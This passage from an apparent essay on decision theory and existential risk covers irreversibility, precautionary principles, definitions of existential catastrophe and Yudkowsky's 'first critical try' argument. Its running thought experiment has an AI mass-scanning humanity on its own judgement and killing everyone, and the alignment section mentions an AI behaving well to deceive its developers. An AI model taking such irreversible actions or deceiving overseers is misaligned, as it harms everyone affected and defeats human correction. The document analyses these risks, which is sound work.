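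Which reason is stronger depends on relative risk aversion, a measure of how quickly extra money loses its value as a person gets richer. In Epstein's model, a person who expects better information saves more if their relative risk aversion is below 1, the same amount if it is exactly 1, and less if it is above 1. In the last case, the prospect of learning leads them to keep fewer options open.

Epstein's general condition depends on how the value of one more unit of flexibility, such as an extra acre of farmland or pound of savings, varies with what the agent believes after receiving information. Better information spreads those possible beliefs further apart. If a graph of the value against those beliefs curves upwards, the spread raises the average value, and the agent should keep more flexibility. If the graph curves downwards, the agent should keep less. If it does neither consistently,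 whether to keep more or less depends on the kind of information.

*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* reports that the effect holds more widely than economists had generally recognised, but confirms that it fails when people are very reluctant to shift consumption between periods. The savings example has much the same problem.

These exceptions barely weaken the case for delaying a mass scan. Scanning everyone at once is an all-or-nothing act, so Epstein's short proof applies. If the AI were instead choosing how many people to scan this year, its decision would resemble the planner's, and the people it left unscanned would correspond to the unpaved farmland. The savings result is more useful as a warning that "keep your options open" does not hold for every decision.

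### Small risks that repeat

So far the AI has made one decision. A government or an AI makes many, and even if the risk in each one seems acceptable, disaster can become very likely over time.

If a society accepts a 1 per cent chance of extinction every year, its chance of surviving a century is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent, and its chance of surviving two centuries is about 13 per cent. Averages can hide this danger. Suppose one society grows 2 per cent richer every year without any danger, while another grows 5 per cent richer in a good year but has a 1 per cent chance each year of destroying itself. Even if extinction counts as zero wealth, the second society's wealth grows faster on average, although it will probably destroy itself within a century.

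| After 100 years | Safe society | Risky society |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of surviving | 100% | 37% |
| Wealth if it survives | 7 times as high | 132 times as high |
| Average wealth, counting extinction as zero | 7 times as high | 48 times as high |

The risky society looks almost seven times better by average wealth, even though it probably no longer exists. The few societies that survive and become extremely rich pull up the average.

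Part of the puzzle comes from treating wealth as a measure of how well people's lives go. Becoming 132 times richer probably isn't nineteen times better than becoming 7 times richer, and an economist who adjusts for this may prefer the safe society. But if the figures already measured everything of value, the risky society would have the higher expected value, and anyone who still preferred the safe one would have to reject expected value as a guide or explain what the figures left out.

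Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) reject cost-benefit analysis for risks of total ruin in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*. They use the mathematics of ruin from gambling and insurance. A gambler who loses everything can't place another bet, however good the next one would have been. They call this an absorbing barrier, a point from which no recovery is possible. An act with a one in ten thousand chance of ruin seems safe, but someone who repeats it 7,000 times has only about an even chance of surviving. As the number of repetitions grows, the probability of ruin approaches 1. They conclude that people must treat any genuine risk of total ruin "as if it were inevitable".

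Ruin becomes certain only if people keep taking the risk and it doesn't shrink fast enough. If the risk of extinction were 1 per cent this year and halved every year after that, the chance of surviving forever would be about 98 per cent. And a single mass scan with a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone would leave a 90 per cent chance that nobody died.

Taleb and colleagues answer the last example by arguing that if a one-off risk is reasonable today, another will seem just as reasonable tomorrow. An AI that allowed itself one act with a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone would need a reason to refuse the next, so it should consider what would happen if it followed the same policy every time. This is a good reason to limit the total risk an agent may take over its lifetime, but it doesn't make each individual risk equivalent to certain death.

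### An infinite loss

Taleb and colleagues also make an argument that doesn't depend on repetition. They measure harm by adding up the destruction over all the time it lasts, so ruin that lasts forever does infinite harm. Even a tiny probability of infinite harm gives an infinite expected loss, which no finite benefit could outweigh. They therefore think people should avoid ruin without weighing harms against benefits.

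The same method would make some benefits infinite too, although Taleb and colleagues call benefits "necessarily finite". A discovery that slightly improved life for all future generations would have benefits that last as long as the loss. If humanity's future is very long but not endless, both totals are finite and people can compare them in the usual way. Extinction would still be enormously bad, but the comparison would no longer settle every decision in advance.

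This objection doesn't affect their point about scepticism. Taleb and colleagues argue that distrust of climate models is a reason for governments to do more about climate change, though people who distrust the models sometimes infer the opposite. If the models are unreliable, the range of possible outcomes is wider, which makes both very good and very bad outcomes more likely. An extremely good outcome can't compensate people who have died out. Likewise, an AI that doubted the science of memory should become more reluctant to scan everyone, since its ignorance makes a fatal mistake more likely.

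They also reject waiting for proof of harm. Doctors can test a drug on a small group and stop if patients fall ill, but evidence that an act causes extinction comes only when the extinction happens. Under their principle, anyone who proposes an act with a suspected risk of severe and widespread harm must show with near certainty that it is safe.

### What precaution costs

In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein takes a more moderate approach. His Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle has regulators weigh the benefits of caution against what they must give up for it. In the scanning example, the AI gives up 1.8 to avoid an expected loss of 5. If delay meant giving up so much that waiting was worth less than acting, an agent that used only the quasi-option calculation would stop waiting. Taleb and colleagues would still forbid the scan, because they don't allow any finite gain to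 justify a risk of killing everyone.

Sunstein adds a second rule for catastrophes, the Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle, which calls for special precautions against the worst cases. He argues that people often underestimate the expected loss from a catastrophe even when they know its probability, and that in other cases they can't calculate the expected loss because they don't know the probability. The second problem may apply to the AI's 90 per cent, since nobody has a record of past cases from which to work out how often a theory of personal survival is true.

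In *The Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein (2002) accepts a weak form of the precautionary principle but objects to strong forms. The weak form says only that a lack of decisive evidence of harm shouldn't by itself prevent regulation. A strong form would forbid any act that might cause serious harm until somebody had shown it to be safe. Sunstein argues that regulating and doing nothing can both cause harm too, so a strong principle, taken literally, forbids every option and gives no guidance.

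Critics of his argument say it exaggerates how evenly the risks are balanced. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Wall Street Journal Editorial Revives the Sport of Precaution Bashing* considers the choice between drilling for oil at sea and building nuclear power stations. Both carry serious risks, but saving energy could make many of the wells unnecessary, and the article says that saving energy has no appreciable risk. Sometimes precaution seems to forbid everything only because somebody has left out the safest option. An AI that presented a mass scan as the only alternative to letting people die could be making this mistake.

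Taleb and colleagues avoid much of the charge by limiting their principle to ruin that could spread through a whole system. They would use ordinary cost-benefit analysis for small amounts of nuclear power, because the damage from an accident would be local. They would severely limit genetically modified crops, which they think could spread uncontrollably and irreversibly harm ecosystems worldwide. What the principle recommends therefore depends mostly on a prior judgement about which dangers are systemic. Someone who thought a harmful crop would die out locally could accept the whole argument about ruin and still plant the crop.

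A mass scan clearly meets the test set by Taleb and colleagues, because one false belief would kill everyone at once. Scanning a few volunteers would put only those people at risk. Taleb and colleagues also recommend dividing investments equally among many unrelated risks, so that no single error can destroy everything. An AI that followed this advice would never use one untested method on all of humanity, however small the chance of error seemed.

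Even if precaution is reserved for ruin, waiting could also end in ruin. If acting and waiting both carry an infinite expected loss, comparing their expected losses can't show which is better. A more practical rule is to choose the option with the lower total probability of ruin. Suppose a mass scan has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone but would end all other threats to humanity, which together carry a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction each year. Waiting ten years would add a risk of about 1 per cent. The added risk would reach 10 per cent after about 105 years, so the AI would have a long time to look for a safer method. If the yearly risk were 2 per cent, the added risk would reach 10 per cent in just over five years.

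## How unrecoverable loss enters the case for prioritising existential risk

An agent that tries to minimise the probability of ruin has to know what counts as ruin. A gambler is ruined when the money runs out. Philosophers who study existential risk have tried to describe what ruin would be for humanity, and some of them conclude that preventing it matters more than almost anything else people could do.

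### From one person's death to humanity's

In his 2002 paper, Bostrom arranges endurable and terminal risks in a grid, with one row for each size of group.

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | Death |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential catastrophe |

An existential catastrophe is to humanity what death is to a person. The terminal column also includes harms that people survive, such as permanent severe brain injury or a lifetime in prison, because they radically reduce the kind of life a person can lead. Humanity could suffer something similar under a tyranny that never ended. A Nazi-style regime that ruled for a decade would belong in the endurable column, since humanity could eventually recover, though many of the regime's victims could not. Bostrom stresses that calling a disaster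 endurable doesn't make it acceptable.

### What counts as an existential catastrophe

The simplest definition of an existential catastrophe covers only extinction. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, show why this may be too narrow with an example. A totalitarian regime takes over the world, uses mass surveillance to prevent any rebellion and lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano stops people growing food and everyone dies. Under the simplest definition, the eruption is the existential catastrophe, even though humanity had already lost most of what mattered when the regime took power, and something was bound to cause its extinction eventually.

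In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2012), Bostrom calls a risk existential if it threatens the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth, or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable development. He includes "premature" because the universe will eventually become uninhabitable. If humanity had achieved a reasonably large part of its potential by then, Bostrom would call its end an existential success.

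Bostrom refers to intelligent life instead of *Homo sapiens* because he thinks humans might change into something better. In the scanning case, the AI that killed everyone would be intelligent life that began on Earth, so on a literal reading such life would not have gone extinct. He could still count the event as an existential catastrophe, because he includes futures in which an advanced civilisation achieves only a small part of the value it could have achieved and can't put this right. One of his examples is a wealthy civilisation of machines that aren't conscious.

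Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice* defines an existential catastrophe more briefly, as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, asks what "potential" means. If it means the best future that is still possible, almost nothing could destroy it, because even after extinction a random quantum fluctuation could in principle put every atom back in place. If it means how well things would go if humanity always did the best thing from now on, the definition would not count many tyrannies as existential catastrophes, even though they are catastrophic because nobody expects humanity to follow the best course under them.

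Cotton-Barratt and Ord replace potential with expected value. They define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the future's expected value. Greaves leans towards a more precise version and suggests that a large fraction might be 90 per cent, although 50 per cent would also be reasonable.

### Whether the loss has to be certain to last

Suppose civilisation collapses and has a 10 per cent chance of ever recovering. The future is worth 100 if civilisation survives or recovers, 2 if people live at subsistence level until they die out, and 0 if everyone dies at once. Ignoring other risks, the future was worth 100 before the collapse. Afterwards its expected value is 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 2 = 11.8, so the collapse has destroyed 88.2 per cent of the expected value.

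The table compares this with a worldwide tyranny that nobody can ever escape, under which the future is also worth 2.

| Definition | Collapse with a 10% chance of recovery | Tyranny that can never end |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction only | No | No |
| Bostrom: permanent and drastic loss of potential | Unclear | Yes |
| Ord, if potential means the best future still possible | No | Yes |
| Loss of at least 50% of expected value | Yes | Yes |
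| Loss of at least 90% of expected value | No, but only just | Yes |

Cotton-Barratt and Ord illustrate the difficulty for Bostrom's definition with the example of a tyranny that people have a slight chance of escaping. It seems wrong to deny that this is an existential catastrophe, because people have the same reasons to prevent it as they would if escape were impossible. But if they did escape, it would be strange to say that they had suffered a permanent loss.

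Expected value avoids the problem because it can fall and then rise again. If the survivors of the collapse rebuilt civilisation, the future's expected value would rise from 11.8 back to 100. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call a very large gain of this kind an "existential eucatastrophe", and suggest the origin of life as an example. If the last chance of recovery disappeared instead, expected value would fall from 11.8 to 2, and humanity would have suffered a second existential catastrophe.

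An existential catastrophe need not be strictly irreversible. For anyone deciding what to prevent, it is enough that the loss would probably be permanent, because a government can't wait to see whether a collapsed civilisation recovers before deciding whether to avoid the collapse. Bostrom's definition leads to much the same practical advice, because it concerns risks, and a collapse that will probably last carries a risk of permanent loss.

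On the expected-value definition, the loss need not last. Greaves imagines a sadist who creates an astronomical number of people this century, all living in torment. The sadist then dies and life returns to normal. With enough victims, this could be as bad as extinction. She suggests that people who want to focus on realistic dangers could also require the loss to be permanent, since the cases that worry them involve lasting losses.

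In another of her examples, a dictatorship takes over the world and a resistance movement hopes to overthrow it, but only the dictatorship's inner circle knows that advanced AI has made the regime permanent. If the public discovered this, their estimate of the future's value would collapse, but the catastrophe happened earlier, when the regime took power. Greaves therefore asks how much an event would change the future's prospects if it happened, holding fixed what was already true. Similarly, if the scanning AI discovered that copies don't preserve people, it would be learning about a catastrophe it had caused years earlier.

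### The argument for giving existential risk priority

In 1984, Parfit asked people to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people see the greater difference between peace and the first war, but he believed the difference between the two wars was very much greater.

With 8 billion people alive, the first war would kill 7.92 billion and leave 80 million. The second would also kill those 80 million, raising the death toll by only about 1 per cent. But the survivors of the first war could rebuild. Civilisation is a few thousand years old, and Parfit expected the Earth to remain habitable for at least another billion years, so the second war might prevent almost all of human history.

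Bostrom turns the comparison into a calculation:

1. Lives usually have positive value, and two similar lives are worth twice as much as one. It makes no difference when people live or whether they exist yet.
2. At least a billion people could live on Earth for another billion years. That is 10<sup>18</sup> years of life, or 10<sup>16</sup> lives of a hundred years each.
3. An existential catastrophe would prevent nearly all of this.
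4. Reducing the probability of one by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10<sup>−8</sup>, is therefore worth 10<sup>16</sup> × 10<sup>−8</sup>, or 100 million lives.
5. Almost no other way of helping people could do as much good, so anyone acting out of impersonal concern for humanity should concentrate on reducing existential risk.

From this Bostrom derives maxipok, the rule of thumb that people should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one without an existential catastrophe. He doesn't present it as an absolute principle, because people have other moral aims. He also distinguishes it from maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. Some risk of extinction remains whatever people do, so the worst case is always extinction. Maximin would therefore favour whatever brings the most benefit if everyone is about to die, which Bostrom says would be partying.

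The estimate of 10<sup>16</sup> lives is his most cautious one. If civilisation spread through space and most minds ran on computers, he estimates there could be at least 10<sup>52</sup> lives of ordinary length. Assuming this estimate has only a 1 per cent chance of being correct, he values reducing existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point at a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10<sup>20</sup>. His assumptions imply a larger figure of 10<sup>52</sup> × 10<sup>−2</sup> × 10<sup>−20</sup>, or 10<sup>30</sup>.

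These larger figures assume that computer minds would be conscious, which is as doubtful as it was for Anna's upload. Using them also means multiplying an enormous value by a tiny probability, and Bostrom accepts that philosophers haven't settled how to reason about such cases. The argument doesn't need these figures, but it does need some version of step 1. People who think that failing to create a happy person harms nobody will count far fewer losses from extinction, though they will still count 8 billion deaths.

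### The size of the loss and the ability to correct it

The five steps depend on how much value an existential catastrophe would destroy. Writers often add a separate reason for caution, which is that nobody would be left to correct the mistake, but one reason can apply without the other.

Suppose astronomers knew an unstoppable asteroid would destroy the Earth in fifty years. An AI that killed everyone today would deprive humanity of only those fifty years, but nobody could correct the mistake. Or suppose people chose a poor constitution for a civilisation that would last a billion years, and kept the power to amend it. An enormous amount would depend on that constitution, but later generations could improve it.

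As with the road closure, the calculation already accounts for irreversibility. The figure of 10<sup>16</sup> lives is based on extinction being permanent, so an extra penalty for permanence would count the same loss twice.

The inability to correct mistakes does deserve separate attention when people estimate how likely a disaster is. Bostrom points out that the chance of a serious flaw in a scientific analysis may be higher than the chance of disaster the analysis gives. Suppose an AI calculates that a procedure has a one in a billion chance of killing everyone. If there is a one in a thousand chance that its analysis is badly wrong, and a one in a hundred chance of disaster if so, the overall risk is about one in 100,000. That is ten thousand times the AI's figure, and if the disaster happened, nobody would survive to correct the analysis.

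This reason doesn't depend on valuing future generations. Someone who cared only about people alive today could reject the figure of 10<sup>16</sup> lives and still want an AI to check its reasoning much more carefully before an act that could kill everyone now living.

### Survival as a way of keeping options open

People might also be wrong about what a good future is. Bostrom imagines a completely reliable genie that offers humanity any future it wants. Even if everyone agreed on a wish, it could seem ideal at the time and turn out to be dismal. The scanning AI resembles this genie, except that it also chooses the wish.

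Bostrom concludes that people who are deeply unsure of their ultimate aims should preserve their ability to recognise what is valuable and act on it. He hopes for successors who know more, judge better, have more technology and resources, can solve problems that require global cooperation, and whose values have not been corrupted. On this view, survival has value for much the same reason that waiting has quasi-option value, since people may learn something before they have to choose.

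The argument is meant to appeal even to someone who suspects humanity's future will be bad. Suppose a pessimist sees a 40 per cent chance of a future worth +100 and a 60 per cent chance of one worth −100, while extinction now is worth 0. If nobody could change course later, survival would be worth 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 100, or −20, and the pessimist would prefer extinction. But if later generations were certain to recognise a bad future and prevent it, survival would be worth 40. They could prevent it by improving the future or, as a last resort, by choosing together not to continue. Bostrom thinks the power to make that last choice would be beneficial only if people were already wise enough not to use it by mistake.

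The reply is that later generations have to choose well and be free to act. Let *q* be the probability that they recognise a bad future and bring its value up to 0. Survival is then worth 40 − 60(1 − *q*), which is positive only if *q* is more than a third. They would have to discover what was wrong, care about it and have the power to change it. If each had an independent 70 per cent chance, *q* would be about 34 per cent, barely enough. If they could turn the bad future into one worth +100, *q* would only have to exceed a sixth.

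William MacAskill and Guive Assadi give reasons to doubt all three conditions in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026). An immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might refuse to hear moral arguments to avoid changing their mind. Free people might put their own interests first or devote themselves to a mistaken ideology. They might also recognise the right course only after earlier decisions had made it impossible. Humanity must survive to correct its mistakes, but survival is not enough. The case for survival is stronger if people also protect free inquiry and the power to reverse decisions.

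Keeping options open can sometimes require moving forward. Bostrom compares humanity to a rocket in mid-air. If it hovers to save fuel, it will stay up for longer but crash when the fuel runs out. It may do better to burn fuel faster and reach space. He admits that nobody knows humanity's equivalent of the right fuel rate.

### Thorstad: high risk makes the future less valuable

The figure of 10<sup>16</sup> lives depends on humanity surviving for a billion years if it avoids catastrophe now. The philosopher David Thorstad questions this assumption in *High risk, low reward*. Many people who prioritise existential risk also think the risk is high. Ord, for example, puts it at one in six by 2100. Thorstad argues that if the risk stays high, humanity will probably die out before long anyway, so surviving this century gains much less than it seems to.

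He begins with a model adapted from Ord. Every century that humanity survives is worth *v*, and the risk of extinction in each century is *r*. The chance of surviving the first century is 1 − *r*, the chance of surviving the first two is (1 − *r*)<sup>2</sup>, and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore:

*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)<sup>2</sup> + *v*(1 − *r*)<sup>3</sup> + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

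The value of removing this century's risk follows in a few steps:

1. If humanity survives this century, it gains *v* for the century itself and still has the rest of the future, worth *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. Together these come to *v*/*r*.
2. At present, the chance of getting this is 1 − *r*, so the future is worth (1 − *r*) × *v*/*r*.
3. If someone removes all of this century's risk but none of the risk afterwards, the chance becomes 1 and the future is worth *v*/*r*.
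4. The gain is *v*/*r* − (1 − *r*) × *v*/*r*, which is exactly *v*.

With a risk of 20 per cent per century, the future is worth 4*v*, and removing this century's risk raises it to 5*v*. With a risk of 0.1 per cent, the future is worth 999*v*, and removing this century's risk raises it to 1,000*v*. The gain in both cases is *v*, the value of one century. Removing a higher risk raises the chance of survival more, but the future it secures is shorter because later centuries carry the same risk.

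Suppose a billion people live in each century and each lives for a hundred years, so *v* is a billion lives. If the risk stays at 20 per cent, surviving this century is worth five billion lives. Reducing the risk by a millionth of a percentage point is then worth 5 × 10<sup>9</sup> × 10<sup>−8</sup>, or 50 lives, compared with 100 million in Bostrom's result.

Thorstad considers several ways of making the model more favourable. If the value of each century grows linearly with time, removing a tenth of this century's risk is still worth only half of *v* when the risk is 20 per cent. In the original model, reducing the risk by a tenth in every century is worth five-ninths of *v*, and reducing it by nine-tenths is worth 45*v*. These benefits are large but not astronomical.

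He thinks the best reply is that humanity is living through a "time of perils". On this hypothesis, new technologies make the risk high for a few centuries, after which it falls to a very low level if people survive. The next table applies his formula to a starting risk of 20 per cent per century.

| How long the high risk lasts | Risk per century afterwards | Gain from removing this century's risk |
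|---|---|---|
| Forever | 20% | *v* |
| 5 centuries | 1% | about 9*v* |
| 5 centuries | 0.01% | about 820*v* |
| 50 centuries | 0.01% | slightly more than *v* |

The dangerous period has to be short and the later risk extremely low. Thorstad thinks that there isn't enough evidence for this.

An online essay, *Extinction risk and longtermism*, replies that nobody knows the risk to be constant either. It uses an estimate from the Stern Review, a British government report on climate change, of a 0.1 per cent risk of extinction per year. At that constant rate, humanity would have less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years, which the writer finds implausibly low. The danger of nuclear war lasts as long as the weapons exist, but the arrival of superintelligence may be a danger that people face only once. If it turned out well, a friendly superintelligence might remove many other dangers.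 The essay suggests a 5 or 10 per cent chance that something will ensure humanity's long-term survival. When a reader asked why 5 per cent and not 0.5 or 50, the writer said it was a subjective judgement.

Even a small chance of lasting safety changes the result. If there is a 5 per cent chance that surviving this century leads to all of Bostrom's 10<sup>16</sup> lives, surviving it is worth at least 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> lives. Reducing the risk by a millionth of a percentage point is then worth 5 million lives instead of 50. Thorstad's derivation is correct, but that doesn't make its assumptions certain. It shows that the astronomical figures depend both on how large the future could be and on whether risk will fall later.

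His model also does not reduce the loss within the present century. An AI that destroyed everyone's brains would kill 8 billion people even if humanity had been unlikely to survive another thousand years.

### MacAskill and Assadi: smaller choices can become permanent

MacAskill and Assadi accept that the far future may matter enormously, but they reject maxipok. In one of their examples, small terrorist groups could use advanced bioweapons to kill everyone. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1 per cent to zero. But it would also bring lasting authoritarian control and less moral and cultural diversity, making civilisation 5 per cent less valuable at all future times.

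If a future in which humanity survives without the world government is worth 100, the expected value without it is 0.99 × 100, or 99. With the world government, the expected value is 1 × 95, or 95. Under maxipok, the world government is the better choice because it makes extinction less likely, even though the expected value is lower. The world government adds 1 unit by reducing the risk but loses 5 by permanently lowering the quality of the future.

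This result depends on the lower quality being permanent. If there were a 90 per cent chance that later generations would quickly reverse it and a 10 per cent chance that they couldn't, the expected loss would be 0.5 instead of 5, and the world government would be the better choice, at 99.5. The example is therefore as much about keeping decisions reversible as about how to value the future.

Maxipok would be a good guide if almost every possible future were either close to worthless or close to the best. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy. Bostrom suggested something like it when he wrote that many fairly good civilisations might gradually approach the best possible course. He also accepted that the idea of existential risk is less useful if futures vary continuously from bad to good.

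They discuss three arguments for Dichotomy:

- **Good societies may improve until they are nearly ideal.** MacAskill and Assadi doubt this for the same reasons that they doubt successors will always choose well.
- **There may be a limit to how good a future can be.** If a peaceful, happy society of a hundred billion people is already close to the limit, most futures in which humanity survives might be close to it too. But there seems to be no similar limit on how bad a future can be, so futures could still vary widely below zero.
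- **The best use of resources may be vastly better than all others.** Only a civilisation that devoted itself to that use would then achieve much. MacAskill and Assadi are undecided about this, but point out that different groups may control different parts of space. If one group uses half the resources in the best way and the others don't, the future has about half the value it could have had.

MacAskill and Assadi think this century is at least as likely to fix some values or institutions indefinitely as it is to bring extinction. This challenges a possible defence of maxipok, that extinction is permanent while the effects of smaller choices fade over thousands of years. People could have an advanced AI enforce a constitution. It could store exact copies of itself in many places and check them against the original, so its aims wouldn't drift the way human officials' aims do. Groups that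 settle distant star systems might also be able to defend them against much stronger attackers, which would make the first division of territory permanent.

Someone with a temporary advantage could use it to gain a lasting one. A dictator who was secure for only ten years could use that time to find ways to stay in power for another twenty, and during those twenty acquire an AI that made the regime permanent. MacAskill and Assadi therefore recommend delaying decisions that could have permanent effects, or making them expire unless people renew them. They suggest renewal clauses in treaties on the rights of digital beings and a temporary ban on claiming territory in space.

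Their argument extends the idea of an unrecoverable mistake to losses too small to count as existential catastrophes. If an AI gave everyone a slightly worse life that nobody could ever change, the loss would be as permanent as extinction. Extinction is no less serious under this objection, but a policy can't be judged only by whether humanity survives. A reader of Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the paper, raised the more practical difficulty that people don't know which actions reduce existential risk. Slowing AI development might reduce it, but so might continuing in the hope of solving alignment before less careful developers build a dangerous system.

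### Cremer and Kemp: whose idea of potential

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) object to the definitions themselves. They think the field's most influential work rests on three contested beliefs: transhumanism, which favours moving beyond the present human form; total utilitarianism, which aims for the greatest possible sum of well-being; and strong longtermism, which lets effects on the far future decide what people should do now.

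Bostrom counts permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, as an existential catastrophe. Technological maturity means a level of economic productivity and control over nature close to the highest achievable. This definition worries Cremer and Kemp because it puts a future in which people live sustainably and as equals for a billion years, without much new technology, in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. They doubt that most people would agree, and they cite a survey in which fewer than a quarter of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the broader family of theories that includes utilitarianism.

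Ord leaves humanity's "potential" undefined, proposing that humanity should first make itself safe and then spend a long period deciding what kind of future it wants. Cremer and Kemp object that people can't tell whether their potential is safe until they know what it consists of. People also have to make disputed choices while they are making humanity safe. Someone who hopes to overcome human biology would see slowing technology as a threat to humanity's potential, while others think that speeding it up is the greater danger. Cremer and Kemp want a wider public to help decide which risks are worth taking.

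They recommend studying how likely extinction is separately from whether it would be bad and from what makes a society good. Researchers could then estimate the chance that an engineered virus would kill everyone without first agreeing on how valuable a billion future lives would be.

Greaves is less sure that definitions should avoid values. People discuss existential catastrophes because they would be so bad, and a definition limited to extinction leaves out permanent tyranny, which almost everyone wants to avoid. Bostrom also offers reasons for preventing extinction that don't depend on adding up lives. He quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who sees humanity's future as a vast shared project that includes searching for knowledge, developing the arts and parents' hopes for their grandchildren. People might also have a duty to pass on what their ancestors left them. Cremer and Kemp accept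 that many moral theories oppose extinction, but deny that they all give the far future the same overwhelming importance.

In the scanning case, the choice of definition could decide what the AI does. An AI that measured humanity's potential by the number of good lives that computers could run might accept Bostrom's figure of 10<sup>52</sup>. It would then regard 8 billion biological deaths as a tiny loss if they made that future even slightly more likely. An AI that had to avoid human extinction itself would not be allowed to make that trade, whatever it believed about uploads.

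## Whether superintelligence allows learning from failure

Engineers have made aircraft, bridges and medicines safer partly by studying the ones that failed. Bostrom calls this the reactive approach, in which people see what happens, limit the damage and learn from it. He considers it "unworkable" for existential risks, because the first failure would leave nobody to learn from it.

He also doubts that people can rely on institutions that grew out of experience with other dangers. A government that has dealt with floods knows roughly how often rivers burst their banks, and voters who remember the last flood will pay for a barrier. People have no such experience of human extinction, so they may find it hard to take the danger as seriously as they should. Preventing extinction is also a global public good. Every country benefits whether or not it pays, so each has a reason to leave the expense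 to others.

People can still learn from smaller accidents with the same technology. The dispute over superintelligence is mostly about how much such accidents could teach them.

### What a clean record proves

Humanity's survival so far is poor evidence that extinction is unlikely, because nobody observes their own extinction. If a species had a 50 per cent chance of dying out each century and happened to survive for ten centuries, its members would look back on an unbroken record of survival, just as they would if the species had never been in danger. *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), a paper by Ćirković and colleagues, applies this idea, known as an observation selection effect, to human extinction.

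Philosophers disagree about how much such a record of survival proves. Imagine 1,000 planets with a 50 per cent risk of extinction per century and 1,000 with a 1 per cent risk. After ten centuries, people would remain on about one of the dangerous planets and 904 of the safer ones. Someone who could be any of these survivors should conclude that their planet is almost certainly one of the safer ones. But someone who believes there is only one inhabited planet may answer that they could only ever have observed survival, so it is no evidence about the risk.

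Evidence from elsewhere can sometimes avoid the problem. Some people have worried that a particle accelerator might create a tiny black hole that would consume the Earth. Bostrom mentions the reassuring reply that cosmic ray collisions already reach far higher energy densities in nature. The Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, since nobody would be here to report anything else. But cosmic rays also strike the Moon, and it is still there.

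Nobody has built a superintelligence, so it has no track record. Developers have experience only with weaker systems. If one of those systems ran 300 times without a disaster, a statistician could say with 95 per cent confidence that the chance of disaster was below about 1 per cent per run. That estimate applies to later runs only if they resemble the first 300, and runs of a much more capable system might not.

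### The first critical try

Yudkowsky makes this difficulty central to MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, an essay he wrote in 2022 for the research institute he co-founded. He argues that developers have to succeed on the "first critical try", the first time they operate an AI intelligent enough to kill everyone if it is misaligned. His argument has five steps:

1. Developers can't align such an AI by letting it make mistakes and correcting them, because one mistake could kill everybody.
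2. They must therefore work out their methods on systems too weak to do this.
3. The methods must then work on a system that is strong enough. It will have options that the earlier systems lacked, and may think in new ways.
4. Some problems may appear for the first time in that system, or return after seeming to be solved.
5. If the methods fail, nobody is left to try again.

Yudkowsky's main example of step 4 is an AI that behaves well to deceive its developers. He expects such deception to emerge only in fairly capable systems. If it appears about as early as the average alignment problem, roughly half of all alignment problems will appear later. Developers could try to produce these later problems deliberately in a laboratory, but they would have to predict all the dangerous ones, reproduce them in weaker systems and find solutions that still worked in stronger ones.

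The thought experiment shows how a flaw in an AI can be harmless until the AI becomes powerful. The belief that scans preserve people might lead a chatbot to write a bad philosophy essay, but it could lead a superintelligence to kill everyone. Developers could have discovered this particular flaw by asking the AI, which had no reason to hide its view, but only if they recognised that the view was wrong.

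Yudkowsky would accept a powerful AI with a less than 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people, so he isn't demanding perfection. He also thinks that alignment is possible in principle, and that researchers with unlimited retries would find working methods within a hundred years. If each attempt had an independent 10 per cent chance of success, a single attempt would probably fail, but twenty attempts would give an 88 per cent chance of at least one success.

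He also doesn't think one careful developer can solve the problem by waiting. He estimates that five other developers will be able to destroy the world within two years of the leading developer gaining that ability. An agreement among the most powerful developers would delay this, but he thinks only a complete halt to progress in both hardware and software would prevent it.

### Comparisons with space probes

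Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to Adler's review, they compare controlling a superintelligence to the most difficult space missions and consider it harder. Engineers can only approximate the conditions on Mars until a spacecraft reaches its atmosphere, and the Mars Polar Lander seems to have crashed because they hadn't anticipated those conditions perfectly. According to a *Book Review* on LessWrong, the prediction in the book's title concerns superintelligence built under roughly present conditions with roughly current techniques, a qualification the title omits.

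Yudkowsky (2026) describes two more missions in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*. The Viking 1 lander had worked on Mars for six years when its battery began to fail. Its engineers had designed it to accept new software by radio, so in 1982 they sent an update to protect the battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could not receive a correction, and the engineers never regained contact.

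Mars Observer, which cost $813 million, stopped communicating in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that a valve leaked fuel vapour, which built up in the pipes during eleven months of weightlessness and exploded when the engine restarted. Yudkowsky argues that even testing everything in a vacuum chamber would not have reproduced those exact conditions. The engineers understood the physics extremely well and had experience from earlier probes, but this probe had never flown before.

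These cases show that competent people can test something carefully and still fail, but not how often this happens, because Yudkowsky chose missions that failed. Carlsmith (2024) points out in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* that people landed on the Moon at the first attempt, after practising in safer conditions similar enough to give them confidence. Yudkowsky himself says that well-run space missions succeed more often than not.

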